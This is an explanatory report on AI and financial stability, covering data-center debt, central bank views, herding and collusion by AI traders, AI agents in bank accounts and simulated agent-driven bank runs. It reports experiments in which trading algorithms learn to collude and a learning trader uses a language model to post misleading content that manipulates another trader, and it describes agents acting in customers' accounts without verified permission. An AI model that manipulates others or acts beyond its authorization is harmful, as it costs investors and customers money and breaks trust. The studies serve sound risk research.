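A crash may leave behind worse assets this time. Fiber-optic cable from the telecom boom remained useful for decades, but an AI campus consists mostly of computing equipment, which loses value as soon as better chips come out. A lender who takes over a failed data center therefore has less time to wait for demand to recover.

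Only a mild recession followed the dotcom and telecom crash, as Labonte noted, and shareholders took much of the loss. In 2008 the losses fell on banks and other institutions that had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage debt they thought was safe. The AI boom began much like the dotcom boom, with companies spending their own profits, but it becomes more like 2008 as more of the money comes from debt.

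In August 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that the housing boom had reached 6.6% of GDP at its peak, more than twice the size of the data-center buildout (The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026)). But Van Nieuwerburgh projects about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year for eight years, which is more than half of the housing peak. It would also be larger relative to the economy than the American railroad, electrification or telecom booms.

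His projection depends on developers finishing 183 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2032. They may fall short, if only because there isn't enough electricity. Lower spending would mean less debt, but it would also disappoint shareholders of the chip companies that expected the orders.

### Bessent against the central banks

Others have made a reasonable case for Bessent's conclusion. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August that he did not see "a bubble kind of situation". He said he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now" because the companies borrowing had high earnings.

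Adrian (2026), in a contribution to the ECB's annual forum, argues that the AI boom does not yet look like a classic bubble, because investors are still choosing between companies. Shares in some chip makers have soared, while parts of the software industry have sold off sharply because AI may replace their products. In a bubble, Adrian would expect prices to rise across the whole sector. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because investors in 1999 also sold shares in older businesses that they expected the internet to ruin, while paying far too much for internet companies.

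The Bank of England disagrees with Bessent, but its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, may offer the best evidence for his view. The report records repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. These swings made markets volatile, but problems in one market rarely spread to others, and the UK financial system held up well through several small shocks.

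The Bank nevertheless warns that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve's 31% is higher because it also covers other AI borrowers and compares them only with nonfinancial companies.

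The two central banks roughly agree on the larger total. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate as slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt already issued. Adding the seven companies' $800 billion of debt to the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion gives about $3.8 trillion, although the two lists of companies may differ.

The Bank is also concerned that several problems could arise at once. AI companies need so much capital that they may be helping to push up interest rates around the world, and higher rates put pressure on governments with large debts and households with mortgages. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) adds that the Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls.

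The Federal Reserve's position is somewhere in between. According to 樊's summary, it describes the banking system as sound, and household and business debt and the risk of sudden funding withdrawals as moderate. It is concerned about high asset prices and heavy borrowing by hedge funds and large life insurers. It treats the links between AI companies, private lenders and public markets as a weakness to monitor closely, but does not predict a crisis.

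Bessent could be right that an AI slump would stay contained, since the banks are strong, the biggest borrowers are profitable, and shareholders would take a large part of the losses. But he is more confident than the evidence allows. The Federal Reserve cannot measure all the private debt, and nobody can rule out a chain of losses without knowing who is exposed. Barr said in Milan on 16 November that the lack of transparency "can exacerbate selloffs", because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

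Bessent would also have had good reason to sound calm even if he was worried, because a Treasury Secretary who announces a systemic risk during a sell-off may make it worse. Regulators' choice of research topics is more informative than his remarks. The day Barr spoke, Kevin Warsh said that Federal Reserve staff had begun to model different outcomes for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment. Modeling a disappointment would be most useful if the staff traced losses through private lenders and insurers as well as banks, since the published figures are weakest for private lenders and insurers.

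## AI agents in trading and bank deposits

In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), his fourth speech on AI in a year, given in Milan on 16 November, Barr discussed data-center debt and also described the risks of AI acting by itself. Traders who rely on similar models could all make the same move, and self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. AI agents could act in customers' bank accounts without permission, and authorized agents could move deposits fast enough to speed up a bank run.

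Most of this has not happened yet, so nearly all the evidence comes from experiments and simulations. Barr said that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet widespread, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). However, big banks have already seen AI agents in customers' accounts.

### Herding with and without copying

Traders can herd by copying one another. Suppose a share is equally likely to be good or bad, and each trader's research is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another, and everyone can see the earlier trades. The first two traders buy. The third trader's research points to a bad share, but the two purchases suggest that the earlier traders' research was favorable. Two favorable findings and one unfavorable one still leave a 70% chance that the share is good, so the third trader buys too. So does everyone after that, whatever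 their own research shows.

Economists call this an information cascade. If the share is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two traders both get it wrong and everyone then buys it. In a real market the price rises as people buy, which gives traders less reason to copy each other.

Barr was more concerned about a danger the Council had described in 2024, that traders could rely on similar models and data even if they never watch each other. Suppose 100 funds hold the same bond, and each fund's AI has a 10% chance of misreading a news item and selling. If the mistakes are independent, about ten funds sell, and the chance that 20 or more sell is only about one in 500. If all the funds use the same model, there is a 90% chance that none sell and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of sellers is the same in both cases, but only the shared model creates a serious risk of a crash.

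### Language models in herding tests

The best-known experiment, in the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), repeated classic studies of herding in investment decisions with language models in place of people. The result was reassuring, because the models relied mostly on their own information and less on what the market was doing.

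According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the financial professionals in the original experiment. Cascades appeared in 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and in about 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee suggest that there might be fewer bubbles if investors took more advice from such models.

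But when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to make a profit, they began to herd in situations where herding was profitable. A trading firm would presumably give its agents that instruction. The models had also picked up some human biases. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a conference on financial stability, pointed out that AI could increase or reduce herding, because a program may reflect human bias or be free of it.

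The test also does not detect the danger Barr described. In the laboratory, each model received its own piece of information, and the researchers checked whether it used that information or followed the crowd. The 100 funds in the example would pass as independent because each follows its own analysis, even though all 100 analyses come from the same model.

Other experiments are closer to this case, and their results are less reassuring. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated market in which traders with similar prompts behaved alike enough that it could affect stability. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings when researchers included them in the prompt. TwinMarket simulated up to 1,000 investors, whose optimism spread among them and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. Another study found that market behavior depended on which language model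 the traders used.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes from its simulated markets that it is hard to know in advance whether language models will create a bubble. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders showed many of the habits that economists have documented in people, and together these habits produced familiar market patterns. Changing the prompts could correct the habits, and the paper suggests that regulators could require such "cognitive guardrails". But if every fund adds the same guardrail, the funds will have one more thing in common.

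These simulations are good evidence that AI traders can herd, but they do not reliably show how often they would. They include few of the brokers, lenders and human bargain hunters who can worsen or stop a real slump. The experiments also have not tested whether models herd more under stress, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, and stress is when herding would do the most damage.

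Researchers could learn more by measuring herding in real trades. The standard measure compares how often funds end up on the same side of a trade with how often they would by chance. None of the studies in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applied it to live trading by AI agents. To apply it, a regulator would first have to know which trades came from agents and which models those agents ran on.

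### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Self-learning algorithms can also learn not to compete. Suppose two funds know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | Fund A buys | Fund B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
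| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both funds do better if they both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other stays cautious. Fund A can gain $2,250 that way, but if Fund B notices the higher price and competes for the next two rounds, A earns $2,000 less in each and ends up worse off. After a few repetitions, an algorithm may learn to hold back.

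Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading algorithms can learn to collude. They modeled a market with well-informed speculators, then replaced the speculators with algorithms that learn by trial and error, repeating whatever has made money. The algorithms kept their profits above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they could not make an agreement.

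They did it in two ways. One was the punishment strategy in the example, which Dou and colleagues call a price trigger. It emerged when many of the other investors did not respond to information and there was little random trading. The second condition makes sense because if random orders often move the price by $3, Fund B cannot tell whether Fund A has bought more than its share.

The other way, which the researchers call over-pruning, doesn't require an algorithm to monitor its rivals. Suppose A's algorithm tries buying 4,500 shares and loses money through bad luck. It lowers its estimate of the strategy and stops using it, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Good luck with a cautious strategy causes a less lasting error, because the algorithm keeps using the strategy and corrects its estimate. If B's algorithm learns in the same way, both can settle on small orders.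 Shared design therefore matters here as well as in herding. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes this as "homogenized learning biases".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers use variants of the word 322 times after ruling out any agreement or intent. His objection to the word is fair and could matter in court, because competition law often depends on whether firms agreed to something. Whatever the word, the investors who sold Fund A their shares at $106 still received less than the $108 they would have received under competition.

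Even so, this kind of collusion is unlikely to threaten financial stability. It makes prices less accurate and transfers money to the funds, but a share price that is $2 too low does not make a bank fail. The algorithms also learned in a simulated market that gave them time to settle into a pattern, while real markets keep changing.

Manipulation is more worrying, and Barr warned about it as early as February 2025 (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*). One experiment in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* gave a self-learning trader control of a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%. If many funds relied on the same model to read the news, similar manipulation could influence all of their trades.

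### Agents in customers' accounts

Bank customers can now give an AI agent their login and ask it to manage their money. When the agent logs in, the bank sees the right password and a request to send, say, $5,000 to another bank. The bank may not be able to tell whether the customer asked for that transfer, the agent misunderstood the customer, or the agent belongs to a criminal who stole the password.

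Barr said major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts, and the banks could not verify that the agents were authorized or that their actions matched the customers' instructions. Some news reports went further, including one from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Its *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026) says the agents attempted "unauthorized" operations, but a bank that can't check an agent's permission doesn't know that the agent lacks it. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) notes that Barr was describing reports from banks and gave no count of the accounts involved.

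Three of the largest banks, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America, had already restricted outside agents in October, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Citi doesn't let them log in or make transactions, though customers can still share read-only account data with certain other services. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and will keep its limits until it has worked out who is liable for payments an agent authorizes. JPMorgan cited the danger of thousands of "rogue agents". *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks turn such agents away.

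The law on liability is unsettled. Lawyers told Law360 (*AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*) that the agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. Albu reported that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and some officials think the law may need to spell out how a customer authorizes an agent. PYMNTS reported in *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) that an official overseas raised similar problems on the day Barr spoke.

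One mistaken transfer affects the customer and the bank. But a popular assistant could cause trouble at many banks at once, as a shared software supplier could, if a hacker took control of it or its maker released a faulty update. The banks would then receive many false instructions sent with valid passwords.

### A run on a $100 billion bank

An AI agent can endanger a bank even when it does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of deposits. It has $20 billion in liquid assets, which it can turn into cash immediately, and $90 billion in long-term loans and bonds. Its assets exceed its deposits by $10 billion, which belongs to the bank's shareholders and takes the first losses. Agents control $40 billion of the deposits, or 40%, and move them when a rival bank pays more interest.

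How much deposit money leaves depends on how similar the agents are. In the middle column of the table, every agent moves the money when the rival pays at least half a percentage point more. In the last column, customers have set their agents to move at different rate gaps, spread evenly between zero and two percentage points.

| Rival pays more by | Withdrawals, same trigger | Withdrawals, varied triggers |
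|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | $0 | $5 billion |
| 0.5 points | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 point | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 points | $40 billion | $40 billion |

If the agents' triggers vary, the bank loses some deposits while the rate gap is still small, so it sees the problem and can respond. It gets no such warning if all the agents share the same trigger, because it loses no deposits at a gap of a quarter of a point and then $40 billion at half a point. After paying out its $20 billion of liquid assets, it still needs another $20 billion.

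If the bank has to sell loans and bonds quickly at 85 cents on the dollar, it must sell about $23.5 billion of them and loses $3.5 billion, more than a third of the owners' money. At 70 cents on the dollar, it loses about $8.6 billion, most of the owners' money. By then the customers without agents, who hold the other $60 billion, also have good reason to withdraw their money.

People can already do this without agents. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked for more than $40 billion in a single day (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). That was roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits, compared with 40% in the example. But the bank expected requests for about $100 billion more the next morning, when regulators closed it. Barr warned that agents could compress a day like that into minutes, leaving banks and regulators less time to act.

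Silicon Valley Bank's run had a different cause, though. Its depositors were mostly companies with far more than the $250,000 that deposit insurance covers. They feared losing their money, and a better rate would not have calmed them. An agent that follows interest rates will move insured deposits too, so insurance does not stop the withdrawals. But the bank in the example can stop them by matching its rival's rate. Paying an extra half point on $40 billion costs $200 million a year, or $500 million if every depositor gets it, which is much less than a $3.5 billion loss. The bank has to react before the money has gone, which may mean setting its rates automatically.

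Experts consider a bank run by AI agents possible but unlikely, because of technical hurdles and because depositors rarely bother to move their money (Crosman, 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*). Ordinary transfers between US banks often take a day or more, and banks limit how much a customer can send online. The Federal Reserve can also lend to a sound bank against its loans and bonds if the bank has prepared the paperwork.

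A slower loss of cheap deposits seems more likely at first. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, Albu reported, while agents could move the cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would gain at least $320 a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Apollo's chief economist calculated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

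Because that gap is already wide, an agent would probably move a customer's money soon after being installed. Big banks would therefore lose deposits over months or years, as more people adopted agents. The banks that receive this money are more exposed to the sudden run in the example, since they attracted the deposits with a high rate and could lose them to a bank offering a slightly higher one.

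### Language models as depositors

Fu and colleagues simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, each a language model. In each of twelve rounds, the depositors chose whether to stay or withdraw. Each was told its own balance and the state of the bank's finances one round earlier, but could not communicate with the others. The bank paid withdrawals from cash and then by selling assets at a discount, and it failed if it ran out of money or owed more than it owned. If enough depositors stayed, the bank would survive and pay them all a return of 11.4%.

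The researchers ran the simulation five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%), although nobody had told the models to cause trouble. The researchers then let depositors form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw without notice, and the simulation enforced the promise. With coalitions, the bank failed in only nine runs.

| Model | Bank survived, no coalition | Bank survived, coalition allowed |
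|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GLM | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MiniMax | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Early promises mattered most. When depositors had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. These figures also include other experiments and other kinds of promise. In one of those, the bank paid depositors to stay, which helped less than the unpaid coalition, partly because the payments added to the bank's debts.

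The result need not contradict the herding tests, in which models mostly ignored the crowd, because other people's trades in those tests were only a source of information. In a bank run, each withdrawal leaves less money for everyone else, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a sound reason to go first. Better reasoning does not remove that problem and may make it worse.

Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that it would probably fail if depositors did not coordinate, so the 77% is not a forecast. They did not run the same test on people, so it is unclear whether people would have done better. All fifteen depositors in a run used the same model, while a real bank's customers would use several, and the test did not include the Federal Reserve. When the researchers repeated the test with four of the models under easier conditions, the bank still survived only 3 of 20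 runs without a coalition.

The differences between models suggest that a bank's safety could depend on which assistant its customers prefer. The type of AI also matters. In *Ex Machina*, a simulation of investors who can pull out of a mutual fund, simple trial-and-error algorithms withdrew too early and made the fund more fragile, while language models behaved more as economic theory predicts.

### Barr's three safeguards

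Barr is optimistic about AI in the long run, but 金融界 reports that he said its success depends on safeguards. He wants banks to verify explicit consent for specific actions. He also wants technical controls on what agents can do, and agents that follow both rules and values.

**Consent** is a good safeguard against agents that act without authority. A bank that asks the customer to confirm "send $5,000 to this account" will catch many misunderstandings and thefts. Consent does less to prevent runs, because a customer can approve a standing instruction to move the money whenever another bank pays half a percentage point more. Requiring approval for every transfer brings back some human delay. In the $100 billion example, if a quarter of the customers tapped "approve" within the hour, $10 billion would leave and the bank could pay it from its liquid assets. But customers who see the same alert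 at the same moment may all approve their transfers.

**Technical limits** are the strongest protection against a fast run. If each agent could move only 10% of the original balance a day, no more than $4 billion a day would leave, and the bank's $20 billion would last five days, giving the bank enough time to raise its rate or borrow from the Federal Reserve. The bank has to enforce the limit itself because it can't rely on every developer to build one in. Limits work less well when customers are afraid, since they can withdraw the money themselves, and a customer who knows about the limit has a reason to start withdrawing early.

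**Rules and values** are the vaguest of the three. A rule might forbid an agent from paying anyone new without asking. Values are supposed to guide the agent where no rule applies, but it isn't clear whose interests should count. An agent loyal to its owner should withdraw the money if the bank looks weak. Leaving it there to protect the bank would be more public-spirited, but few people would want to use an agent that did that. In the simulation by Fu and colleagues, depositors without bad values brought down the bank just by protecting themselves.

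As a further safeguard, banks could offer a better rate on savings that require a few days' notice to withdraw, and agents could accept it for customers who do not need the cash right away. A column that Naked Capitalism republished as *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) proposes central bank lending that starts automatically in a crisis. Such lending would match the agents' speed, but a bank that could count on instant loans might keep less cash, and the central bank would have less time to check that the borrower was sound.

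Barr's three safeguards do little to prevent herding or collusion. A trading agent usually has its owner's full consent, and it can stay within its limits while selling the same bond as 99 similar agents. Regulators would have to look at many firms together, starting with which models and data they share.

### Can banks set the pace?

Bessent told the Senate that AI was coming into banking "in a gradual way", referring to its use by regulators and firms. A bank can decide how fast to use AI in its own work and can validate a model before relying on it, but it has far less control over how its customers use AI. Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026, and by mid-October the biggest banks were blocking outside agents.

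Those restrictions are a form of gradual adoption, and they help for now because an agent that cannot move money cannot start a run in minutes. But they may not last. An agent with read-only access can still find a better rate and tell its owner, who can make the transfer with a few taps. Banks may struggle to distinguish a customer from software that works through the customer's own browser. A smaller bank could also attract deposits by allowing agents, and might be less able to survive if those deposits left.

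The big banks also have $47 billion at stake in keeping agents out, because a ban protects their cheap deposits as well as their customers' money. Regulators should therefore not assume every restriction is a safety measure. Limits on the size and speed of transfers would prevent most of the danger and still let customers earn more.

The Treasury's argument that slow adoption can itself be a risk is somewhat persuasive here, because a bank that cannot identify an agent and check its permission can only admit all agents or block them all. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that central banks must also adapt quickly to agents in markets and payments.

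Gradual adoption by banks does even less to reduce the risks of AI trading, because hedge funds can adopt AI as quickly as they like and bank examiners do not supervise them. The SEC and the CFTC are better placed to ask funds which models they use for trading decisions. Starting while few funds let generative AI trade by itself would be easier, because regulators could then compare how similar funds' trades are before and after they adopt it.
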